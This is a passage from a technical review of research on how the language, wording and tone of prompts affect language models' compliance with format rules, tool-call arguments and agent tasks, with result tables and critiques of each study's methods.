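| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| gemma4 31B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
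| Average of 14 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The models scored 3 or 4 points higher in English than in five of the other languages, but no higher than in Chinese. The fact that nine of the 14 models come from Chinese companies can't fully explain the Chinese result, because Google's gemma4 models also did as well in Chinese as in English.

Sun and colleagues measured the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst instruction languages. The gap averaged 0.054 with one constraint and 0.050 with several, and it shrinks as models grow. As a share of the model's average score, it was 26.9% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model small enough for a phone, and 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With several constraints, the figures were 53.8% and 1.2%, but the 53.8% describes a model that scored only between 0.05 and 0.09, too low to be useful for such tasks in any language.

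Model size alone does not determine how much scores vary with the language of the prompt. Hy-MT2 1.8B, a specialised translation model, scored far higher than general models of its size, but its range across prompt languages was also the widest, at 0.12. Its training had made it good at translating under constraints, but not equally good in every language the constraints were written in. The open gemma4 31B had a range of only 0.02, slightly less than Gemini's.

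All 14 models scored higher with English instructions than with Korean ones, which chance alone would hardly produce. The size of the language effect is less clear, because the highest and lowest of seven scores will differ somewhat even if language makes no difference, and Sun and colleagues give no margin of error. Wording is harder to rule out than chance. The instructions are paraphrases of one another in seven languages, so if the Korean ones happened to be less clear, the result would look like a language effect. A study would need several paraphrases per language to separate the effect of wording from that of language.

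The score also combines format with glossary and style, and the results for each kind of constraint are not broken down by instruction language. Across all languages, models preserved JSON or HTML structure in more than 94% of cases when that was the only constraint. When they also had to follow a glossary or a style, the structure score dropped to between 0.55 and 0.72, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of that range. For that model, adding a second or third requirement reduced format adherence far more than changing the instruction language did.

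### The instruction, the source text and the reply

In IFMTBench, the task fixes the language of the reply. Outside translation, users who write in Spanish usually want an answer in Spanish, so comparing English and Spanish prompts changes the language of both the prompt and the reply. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. The instruction, the short text to work on and the required reply could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese, giving 27 combinations. They ran 90 tasks in every combination on 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Max.

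In one type of task, the model reads an administrative notice that mentions several times or places, some of which have since been replaced, and must give only the valid one. A reply succeeds if its content is correct, it is in the right language and it meets the format constraint, such as using a single sentence, avoiding a certain word or adding nothing to the answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage that met the format constraint.

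| Language of | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.4 (87.5) | 75.5 (89.8) | 73.7 (86.6) |
| Source text | 72.9 (87.4) | 75.8 (88.0) | 75.0 (88.4) |
| Reply | 81.9 (88.7) | 71.1 (87.3) | 70.6 (87.8) |

The language of the instructions changed success by less than 2 points, and English did not score highest. The language of the reply changed it by 11 points, almost all of which came from wrong content and words in the wrong language. On format, English replies had an advantage of about 1 point.

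Part of the drop in success outside English comes from a strict rule about the language of the reply. A Chinese reply containing "Room 327" failed because "Room" is English, while "327" alone passed. When Zhan and colleagues rescored some of the replies with a milder rule, the success rate rose from 55% to 64% in Spanish, hardly moved from 53% in Chinese, and stayed at 90% in English. The team had no native Spanish speaker and relied on GPT-5.4 and Google Translate for the Spanish material.

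Format compliance depended more on the type of task than on any of the languages. Models met the constraint 94% of the time when describing a change of plan, but 80% of the time when extracting the valid time or place. In the extraction task, they often failed because they added an explanation to an answer that should have stood alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right content in 92.5% of its replies but met the constraint in only 79.5%, so some of its correct answers were in the wrong format.

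### Tool calls with values in the wrong language

A *tool call* is a structured output that makes a program do something, such as look up a flight or place an order. It consists of a function name and *arguments*, each with a name and a value. Developers usually write the names in English, but the values often come from the user's words, and the model may write those in English or in the user's language.

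Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call the resulting error *argument language mismatch*: the model chooses the right function and the right argument names but gives a value in the wrong language. In one of their examples, a customer writes "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" (add gluten-free bread to my order). The model produces

add_item(item="gluten-free bread")

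where the correct call is

add_item(item="pan sin gluten")

The first call is well-formed and matches the customer's request. But if the shop lists its products in Spanish, a search for "gluten-free bread" finds nothing. An ordinary accuracy score would count the call as wrong without showing that the language of the search term was the cause.

Chauhan and colleagues therefore check each call in five steps. A call can pass a step only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The last column gives the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, passed each step before any extra training.

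| Step | What it checks | The bread order | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation detection | Did the model recognise that a call was needed? | Pass | 99.6% |
| Tool selection accuracy | Did it choose the right function? | Pass | 91.5% |
| Argument completion accuracy | Are all required argument names there? | Pass | 91.5% |
| Argument language consistency | Are the text values in the user's language? | Fail | 52.3% |
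| Function call match | Does the whole call match the correct one? | Fail | 32.3% |

The model lost 8 points for choosing the wrong function, none for naming the arguments, 39 for giving values in the wrong language and 20 for values that were in the right language but otherwise wrong. The language error is less common in practice than the 39 points suggest, because the researchers kept only the 832 cases, about 16% of their translated dataset, in which a value had changed in translation or an untrained model had already made that error.

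How often the model used the wrong language depended on the kind of value. When the schema gave a fixed list to choose from, 92.3% of the untrained model's values were in the right language, compared with 61.7% for names of places and other entities and 48.5% for free text. Developers can avoid much of the problem by offering a list of permitted values wherever the tool allows it.

Whether a value is in the "wrong" language depends on the tool. In another of the examples, "Reserva un vuelo a París para mañana" (book a flight to Paris for tomorrow), the call scored as correct has the destination "París" and the date "mañana". Many booking systems would accept "Paris" without the accent but reject "mañana" because they require a date in figures, so a call that gets full marks here could fail in real software.

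### When only English values count

Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, scored values by the opposite rule. They assumed a tool that accepts only English, so "gluten-free bread" would pass and "pan sin gluten" would fail. Both rules are valid because both kinds of tool exist, but a model that always copied the user's words would do well in one study and badly in the other, and readers could not tell why from the scores alone. Stating the expected language of each value in the schema at least makes clear which rule applies.

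Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 to translate requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo (a Nigerian language). Speakers of each language checked the translations. The leaderboard is a widely used English test of tool calls, and Chauhan and colleagues also built on it. The function names, argument names and tool descriptions stayed in English. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and several sizes of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1.

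Errors rose with requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. For Chinese and Hindi, the main cause was that the models wrote an otherwise correct value in the user's language. In Chinese this is largely a matter of convention, which an instruction or a translation step might fix. With Igbo, the models rarely copied words from the request, and more of the errors came from misinterpreting it.

A second version of the requests supports this reading. The researchers translated the requests but left the expected values in English. GPT-5, Llama 3.1 70B and other models made fewer errors than with full translation, and in some cases no more than with the English requests, so they had evidently understood the translated part.

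### Rewording the request for a tool call

Luo and colleagues also varied the wording within each language, making theirs one of the few studies of tool calls to test the effects of both language and wording. They had GPT-5 paraphrase every request and, in a separate version, replace single words with synonyms. They then checked that the meaning had not changed.

Rewording the request raised the number of errors substantially in English. In Chinese, it added few errors when the whole request was translated and an intermediate number when the values stayed in English. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for this difference than models coping better with rewording in Chinese. A value had to match the reference letter for letter, so if the reference is "cheap" and the reworded request says "inexpensive", a model that passes on "inexpensive" fails even though it has understood the user.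 When the whole request is translated, the call has usually failed this check already because the value is in Chinese, so rewording can add few new errors.

The interaction in the numbers therefore need not reflect any difference in how well models understand reworded Chinese. It does reflect a practical risk that, if a tool accepts only one exact string, a user who chooses a synonym can break the call in any language. Translation can have the same effect. One request mentioned a "queen-size bed", which has no strict equivalent in many languages. The researchers accepted a translation meaning "a large bed", although a model that read it could hardly be expected to produce "queen-size".

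They tried three remedies that leave the model unchanged: telling it to give all values in English, translating the request into English first, and translating the values afterwards. With DeepSeek V3.2, all three reduced the number of values in the wrong language for Chinese and Hindi. Translating the request first generally worked better than translating the values afterwards, since the translator could see the whole sentence. None restored accuracy to the English level, partly because a translated value often differs in wording from the reference. For Igbo, the remedies did little because there were few mismatches to repair, and they sometimes added errors.

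### Training models to use the right language

Chauhan and colleagues tried to correct the error in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on Spanish examples. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce correct calls, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it generates its own calls and receives a score for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, worked best. It samples several calls for the same request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The most effective scoring scheme for GRPO gave separate credit for each argument value, so a call with one value in Spanish and one in English scored higher than a call with both in English.

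| Qwen2.5-14B | Values in the right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Added instruction to keep the user's language | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| *Similar training budget* | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 75.3% | 54.0% |
| *Best version of each model* | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 67.4% |
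| GRPO | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 79.3% | 61.3% |

With a similar budget, reinforcement learning was clearly ahead. But when the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and picked the one that did best on separate validation data, fine-tuning beat both alternatives, raising the share of correct calls from 32.3% to 67.4%. This gain is plausible because the model already interpreted the request correctly and only had to learn to copy the user's words consistently.

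That reversal holds for a test in which 17% of the examples used a function that had occurred in training. On a harder test, in which only 6% did, the researchers compared the methods only at a similar budget. Fine-tuning raised the rate of correct calls from 22.2% to 26.8%, and GRPO raised it to 42.7%. Reinforcement learning may therefore be worth the extra effort for tools that a model has never seen, but nobody has shown that it would still do better than a well-chosen fine-tuned version.

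Training in Spanish also helped in other languages. The share of calls with values in the right language, averaged over Italian, Dutch and French, rose from 45.6% to 57.9% with fine-tuning and 57.7% with GRPO. GRPO improved the results in all three languages, but fine-tuning made them slightly worse in Dutch.

Fine-tuning on tool calls lowered the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems in English from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 70.4%. Results in other languages were mixed. Developers who fine-tune a model on tool calls therefore have reason to check that it still performs well on other tasks.

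*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) reports that existing models answered Bulgarian requests with wordy, inconsistent text around function calls. Fine-tuned versions, called TUCAN, produced clean calls that a program could parse and improved function-calling accuracy by up to 28.75%.

### The query, the tool description and the system prompt

A developer who serves Arabic speakers chooses the language of the tool descriptions and the system prompt, while the user chooses the language of the query. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) varied the three separately, in eight combinations of English and Arabic. The researchers translated the Berkeley test mostly by machine and ran 14 types of task on five open models: gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Qwen3.

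They then compared pairs of results in which only the query, only the tool descriptions or only the system prompt changed language. English queries did better than Arabic ones in 350 comparisons and worse in 10, with 32 ties. English tool descriptions did better in 322 and worse in 37. The language of the system prompt mattered much less, though English still had a small, statistically significant advantage. These counts measure how consistent the effects are but not how large, because a one-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead. Kubrak and colleagues put the average loss from Arabic queries at 5–10%.

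When the query was in Arabic, translating the tool descriptions into Arabic as well usually left accuracy the same or lowered it further. Developers using these models would do better to leave the descriptions in English.

The loss also grew with task complexity. It was smallest when the model only had to decide whether any tool was relevant or make a single call. When a request needed several functions, accuracy was typically 70–95% in English and 50–75% in Arabic. In multi-turn conversations, accuracy was often below 40% in English and below 20% in Arabic.

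Kubrak and colleagues' measurements do not establish their conclusion that the models struggle to understand requests in Arabic. As in *Lost in Execution*, a call had to match the values of a reference call, so a sensible value in the wrong language or wording counted as an error, just as a misunderstanding did. Some of the loss may also come from errors in the machine translation, which people checked only lightly.

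### Whole tasks in Southeast Asian languages

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on complete customer-service tasks rather than single tool calls. The tasks are set in a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. One model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which must follow company rules, call tools and leave the database in the right final state. The paper tests GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B as agents in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese.

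| What is in the other language | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| The tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| The conversation, tools, company rules and database | 0.51 |

Changing only the language of the conversation lowered scores by about 1 point. This is a much smaller drop than in the Arabic study, although the models, languages and tasks all differ. Translating the tool descriptions lowered scores more, as it did in Arabic, but that setting included only two of the three agents, so the 0.55 is not strictly comparable with the other figures.

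When everything was translated, success ranged from 0.45 in Thai to 0.58 in Chinese. Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. Qwen3-235B completed 59% of the shop tasks in English but 25% when everything was in another language.

Malformed calls account for little of this. In the fully translated setting, a model acting as judge found 0.12 violations of a tool's schema and 0.91 wrong arguments per 100 agent turns. The two most common errors, leaving out a required action and breaking a company rule, each occurred more than 6 times per 100 turns. Schema violations were almost four times as frequent as in English and wrong arguments nearly three times, but both were very rare in English. The test software also prevented some failures caused by arguments in the wrong language, because it converted translated values back into English before running a call. A developer can build the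 same conversion into a real system if the values come from a known list.

English results predicted average success in the other languages fairly well. Across the nine combinations of agent and company, the correlation between English and each other language was between 0.90 and 0.96. Nguyen and colleagues ran every task three times and calculated how consistently an agent repeated its successes. English results predicted this consistency less well, with correlations ranging from 0.88 for Chinese down to 0.49 for Thai. An agent that repeats its successes dependably in English may therefore be erratic in Thai, and a single run per task would not reveal this.

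## Do tone and wording change whether a model follows format instructions?

In English, rewording a format instruction can change how often models follow it, in some tests by 20 percentage points or more. The best wording differs between models and between kinds of format. There is much less evidence on tone in other languages. Researchers have varied politeness in Hindi and Spanish prompts and formality in Javanese ones, but none appears to have checked the replies against a schema.

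### Rewording the whole request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write nine variants, which they call *cousin prompts*, of each of the 541 English prompts in IFEval. Three of the nine change only the surface wording, three add a requirement, and three slightly change the task or the constraint. For example, one original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and a rewording asks for "a blog-style article" with the same minimum.

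Their measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of items on which a model meets the requirements in all k versions of the prompt. A model that passes three versions out of four gets nothing for that item. They tested 46 models, five of which appear here:

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
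| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 followed the original prompt but failed at least one rewording on 5.5% of the items, and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B did so on 16.6%. These flips don't establish drift, because the score can only fall as k rises. A model with a 95% chance of passing any prompt, however worded, would pass four in a row only 81% of the time if its failures were independent. The score also ignores items that a model failed at first and passed after rewording.

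Repeating a prompt can lower a model's score as much as rewording it, which gives some idea of how much chance could contribute. When Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs on 85.6% of items and Qwen3 8B on 71.0%. Both figures are lower than the scores for four wordings in the table. The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets ten random runs against four runs at temperature 0.

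On prompts that required JSON, six larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed an average of 92.5% of individual prompts but passed all ten versions of an item only 56.8% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 17 items, and six of the nine variants of each original prompt change more than the wording. The drop therefore can't be used to estimate how rewording alone affects JSON output.

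### Rewording only the format rule

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording better by keeping each task fixed and changing only the sentence that states the rule. They asked thirteen models to answer 100 short English questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times for each wording. The table gives averages for eleven of the models, leaving out two Gemini models that gave very short replies whatever the wording.

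| Wording of the rule | Replies with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The researchers ran the first wording again in a later experiment and got 49.2%, so chance explains little of the 20-point gap between the first row and the last. The more forceful "never" did about as well as "do not". "Do not fail to" matched the plain instruction, so negative phrasing is not the whole cause. In a further test with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%.

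All five annotators read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as requiring exactly N words, yet this wording lowered models' compliance by 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model released in May 2026, met the word count 80.7% of the time with the plain instruction and 24.0% of the time with "Use no word count except N".

Counting words is an unusual skill for a language model, so Zhan and colleagues also ran a small test with JSON. A reply passed only if its entire visible text was valid JSON with exactly the required keys. They gave six models the rule worded as a positive instruction, as a prohibition and as something to avoid.

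| Model | Positive | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 70.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0% | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

"Avoid" did best on average in the JSON test, although it did badly in the word-count test. Its lead comes from one model, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without that model, average compliance is 14.3% with the positive wording and 13.7% with "avoid". DeepSeek Chat, the only model that usually complied, also did better with the positive wording. The choice of wording may matter a great deal for a particular model, but these results don't show that "avoid" is good phrasing for JSON.

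### What lies behind a JSON failure

Nearly all the failures in the JSON test were parse failures, and models rarely chose wrong keys. Code fences are a likely cause. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine models on English tasks with a schema in the prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 put fences around all 475 of its first attempts. Fences alone would explain Haiku's zeros in the table above, but not obviously those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced no fences in 502 attempts under Verma's prompts. If fences caused most of the failures, removing them before parsing could shrink or reverse the differences between wordings.

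Verma also tried three system prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5: a standard one, one with a more aggressive format instruction, and one with worked examples. The schema limited the length of some fields, so a reply could fail for having an overlong field or a fence.

| Share of attempts | Standard | Aggressive | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
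| Too long, as first recorded | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Too long, including text inside fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The fourth row shows that the examples reduced the fences without making the model wordier, although the third row suggests that they did make it wordier. A strict parser stops at a fence without measuring the fields, so it missed most of the overlong text under the standard prompt. With fewer fences, it detected more of the overlong text that was already there. In a study that records only the first error in each reply, this could look like a new fault caused by the wording.

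The failure rates are weak evidence that an aggressive tone helps. Verma ran the two alternative prompts after the standard one, with far fewer attempts and without matching the questions, and draws no conclusion about which prompt is better. The attempts also include retries, in which the model had already seen an error message. Verma cites a stronger result by Liu and Meng (2026), who found that rewording a request without changing its content could make a model answer in conversational prose instead of the required format, even at temperature 0.

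### Removing instructions from a system prompt

All of this evidence is in English. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) asked whether the instructions in a long system prompt work together the same way after translation. Mason divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks. The tools or security rules depended on 34 of them, so those had to stay. The other 22 could be removed and covered things like not giving time estimates, not creating unnecessary files and keeping a to-do list.

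Mason used Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, then wrote 22 test messages, or *probes*, one for each removable block. The probes were run on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Each probe produced a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reply followed the instruction being tested. A simple program scored some replies, for instance by looking for forbidden emoji, and a language model scored others.

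With the full prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.853 in English and 0.736 in Spanish. By contrast, Mistral Medium 3.1, from a French company, scored lowest in English (0.726) and highest in Mandarin (0.819).

The removal experiments used only Claude Haiku 4.5. Mason removed one block at a time and measured the change in average adherence. A negative change means the model followed the prompt less well without the block.

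| Block removed | English | Spanish | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 | −0.021 | −0.094 |
| No new files | −0.099 | +0.066 | +0.002 | +0.064 |
| No over-engineering | −0.098 | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.074 |
| Objectivity | −0.054 | +0.102 | −0.032 | +0.015 |

In English, every removal lowered scores by more than the loss of a single rule would explain. A drop of 0.140 in the average of 22 probes equals about three probes going from full marks to zero. In Spanish, most removals raised scores. Mason calls the English instructions cooperative and the Spanish ones competitive.

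Mason then tested the effect of removing blocks in pairs. To cover all 231 possible pairs without testing each separately, the experiment used prompts with several blocks missing, arranged so that every pair was missing together at least once. The mean pairwise effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. The Spanish effect is too close to zero to call "competitive". On average, the Spanish prompt worked about as well with blocks missing as without. Mason did not test whether the difference between the two languages is larger than chance would produce.

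### Rewriting commands as statements

Mason's explanation is that commands carry different social force in different languages. On this view, several commands in English read as coming from one authority, but in Spanish they create competing obligations. A statement such as "X: disabled" gives no order, so it should work the same way in every language.

To test this, Mason rewrote a block that restricts which tools the model may use while saving code changes, replacing a description of a procedure with a bulleted list that had entries such as "Disabled" and "Required". The variance of the scores across the four languages, averaged over the models, fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029 (p = 0.045). In Mandarin, Claude Haiku 4.5 had ignored the original instruction completely but followed the new version every time.

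The next experiment rewrote three blocks of the Spanish prompt. Here are parts of two of them:

| Command | Statement |
|---|---|
| "Utiliza estas herramientas MUY frecuentemente" (Use these tools VERY frequently) | "Frecuencia de uso: muy alta" (Frequency of use: very high) |
| "Debes usar proactivamente..." (You must proactively use...) | "Herramienta Task: Estado: disponible" (Task tool: Status: available) |

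The mean pairwise effect for Spanish moved from +0.010 to −0.055, about halfway to the English figure. Three blocks that Mason had not rewritten also changed from competitive to cooperative. Mason considers the change in these blocks the best evidence for the social explanation, because clearer wording should help only the block it appears in, while fewer commands would help the whole prompt.

### Is tone the cause?

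Rewriting some instructions changed the results, but the experiments don't establish that the change from command to statement was responsible, because the rewriting also changed other things. A bulleted list with one status per item is easier to follow than a paragraph of conditions, whatever its grammar. Layout may well matter, since Mason's second rewriting of the tool block, a compact list in brackets, reduced the variance by only 38%, which was not statistically significant. A fair test would have included an equally clear list of commands, such as "Do not use TodoWrite" on its own line.

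The meaning also changed, from requiring the model to use a tool ("debes usar") to only telling it that the tool exists ("disponible"). That block shifted more than any other. If the overall Spanish figure is a plain average over the 22 probes, this block and one that Mason left untouched account for nearly three quarters of the shift. The untouched block is a rule against "backwards-compatibility hacks". Its scores already varied unusually widely across languages, so its change might be noise rather than a result of less competition from other commands.

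Clarity also explains the results for Mason's own classification of the 22 blocks better than tone does. Scores for "procedural" instructions varied 2.9 times as much across languages as those for "declarative" ones. The procedural instructions set complicated conditions, while the declarative ones state simple rules, some of which are commands of the form "Do X" or "Don't do X".

The result is only just statistically significant. Mason compared the change on the rewritten block's probe with the changes on the other 21 probes. The change on the rewritten block's probe was the largest of the 22, which would happen by chance 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045). This is the lowest p-value the test could give, and a single larger change on another probe would have made the result non-significant. Most of the effect came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's results for the original block are also inconsistent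 between experiments. It scored 1.00 in Mandarin in the first experiment but 0.00 in every language in the rewriting experiment.

Each probe ran only three times, and for some probes (7 in one part of the paper, 18 in another) the model that wrote the reply also judged it. No native speaker checked the translations, and at least one may have removed information. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 in English but 0.22 in Spanish on an instruction to use the "Explore" agent, and Mason suspects the model did not recognize the translation, "explorar", as the name of a tool. The Mandarin prompt was also 57% shorter than the English one. Padding it to the same length did not make the four models disagree more, as Mason had predicted, but that experiment did not repeat the removals.

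Even if tone were the cause, these results would concern developers rather than users, because only the language and style of the system prompt changed. The user's messages stayed in English throughout. Mason also did the three-block rewriting only in Spanish. Without an English version, there is no way to tell whether statements help in Spanish in particular or in any language. None of the probes Mason describes checks a reply against a schema.

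A developer can still test this advice easily by splitting a long conditional rule in the prompt into short, self-contained lines and measuring whether compliance improves.

### Politeness in English, Hindi and Spanish

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of the user's message itself. Their PLUM collection has 1,500 requests for information, with 100 in each of five tones in each of three languages (English, Hindi and Spanish). A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them so that rudeness would sound natural rather than translated. Five models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3) answered every prompt three times, once in a new conversation, once after a polite exchange and once after a rude one, giving 22,500 responses.

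The quality score is the average of eight automatic measures, each from 0 to 1: coherence, grammar, depth, relevance to the prompt, continuity with the conversation, absence of toxic language, conciseness and readability. Averaging the published scores of the five models gives:

| Tone | English example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand..." | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
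| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but..." | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Blunt, challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know...?" | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Disrespectful | "You probably do not even understand..." | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

In Spanish, all five models scored highest with the blunt tone, and the effect of tone was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It was not significant in English (p = 0.21) or Hindi (p = 0.49), so the tests don't support Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that English works best with polite or direct prompts and Hindi with deferential ones. In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more. Responses scored 0.03 higher after a polite exchange than after a rude one.

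The gap between blunt and friendly prompts is 0.09 in Spanish and practically zero in English, which suggests that the effect of tone depends on the language. The researchers analysed each language separately and did not test for this interaction. A significant result in Spanish and a non-significant one in English don't establish that the effects differ.

The score measures neither schema compliance nor factual accuracy. A fluent, readable paragraph that wrongly gave Seville 1.95 million inhabitants would score as well as one with the correct figure. A correct JSON object could score badly because the program measures coherence between consecutive sentences, and the object has none. The readability formula gives higher scores to short words and short sentences, so a tone that only shortened sentences would raise the score. The formula's constants also come from English, so the lower scores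 in Hindi and Spanish are hard to interpret.

Studies of politeness with a clearer measure of correctness go back at least to Yin and colleagues (2024), who varied the politeness of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, models did worse on tasks when the prompts were impolite, and the results differed between languages. Those models are now several generations old.

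### Speech levels in Korean and Javanese

Korean speakers have to choose a level of politeness for almost every sentence because the verb ending expresses it, whereas English speakers can be polite by adding "please". "Please tell me" can be "allyeo jusipsio" (formal), "allyeo juseyo" (polite) or "allyeo jwo" (to a friend). *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) describes six such speech styles, four formal and two informal, although two of the formal ones are falling out of use. A Korean user therefore can't write a neutral prompt the way an English user can, and a test that uses only one style leaves out part of ordinary usage.

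Research on language models has mostly looked at whether replies use the right Korean speech level. *KITE* (2025), a Korean instruction-following benchmark, includes tasks in which the model must switch between honorific and informal speech. *LoCar* (2026) checks whether an in-car assistant uses the right level. Neither tests whether a model returns valid JSON as often when the user writes the informal "allyeo jwo" ("tell me") as when they write the formal "allyeo jusipsio".

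*LoCar* found that language models judging speech level agreed with people only 69% of the time on average and often confused the polite and formal styles, whose endings look alike. Adding a simple rule that checks the verb endings raised agreement to 94%. Researchers who have a model rewrite prompts into several speech levels could use the same rule to confirm that the versions differ.

More relevant evidence comes from *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), for which professional translators put the same Indonesian test items into casual and formal Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. Speakers use the formal registers with parents, employers and sometimes strangers. In Javanese, the registers differ in vocabulary as well as word endings. "Me" is "aku" in casual Javanese and "kula" in formal Javanese, and only about 2,100 of the roughly 3,700 words in each version occur in both.

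The models included Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and several built for Southeast Asia. In Javanese, every model did better with the casual register on every task, from reading comprehension to questions about culture. Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. Aji and Cohn think familiarity explains this. Casual Javanese is the everyday written form and is used in most of the Javanese Wikipedia, while formal Sundanese and Madurese are more common online than formal Javanese.

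If that is right, formal Javanese is hard for models because too little of its vocabulary appears in their training data, regardless of how they respond to politeness itself. Korean verb endings and Spanish "usted" should then have much smaller effects, because they are common in written text and leave most of the words unchanged.

We can learn little about format from the Javanese results, which measure accuracy. Aji and Cohn report each model's best score over several prompting methods. For multiple-choice tasks with open models, these methods included taking the most probable option as the answer, which can't produce a parse failure. On open questions, a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

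### Tone and schemas outside English

No published study appears to vary tone or register within a language other than English and then check the replies against a schema. Any claim that a casual Spanish or Hindi prompt makes valid JSON less likely therefore rests on combining results from neighbouring studies:

| Study | Variation in style or wording | Languages of the varied text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
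| Dong and colleagues | Whole request reworded | English | Verifiable constraints, including some JSON |
| Zhan and colleagues | Format rule reworded | English | Word counts and strict JSON |
| Mason | System instructions rewritten | English, Mandarin, French, Spanish | Following instructions, no schema |
| Mehta and colleagues | Politeness of the user's message | English, Hindi, Spanish | Response quality |
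| Aji and Cohn | Casual or formal register | Javanese, Sundanese, Madurese | Accuracy |

Luo and colleagues reworded requests for tool calls in Chinese and checked the resulting calls, but they did not vary tone.

These studies make it plausible that tone and wording affect format compliance in non-English prompts, because wording alone can change JSON compliance in English and a blunt tone changes some properties of replies in Spanish. But they give no basis for predicting the size or direction of the effect. The word "avoid" lowered compliance with word counts but raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with JSON, and rudeness was associated with higher quality scores in Spanish.

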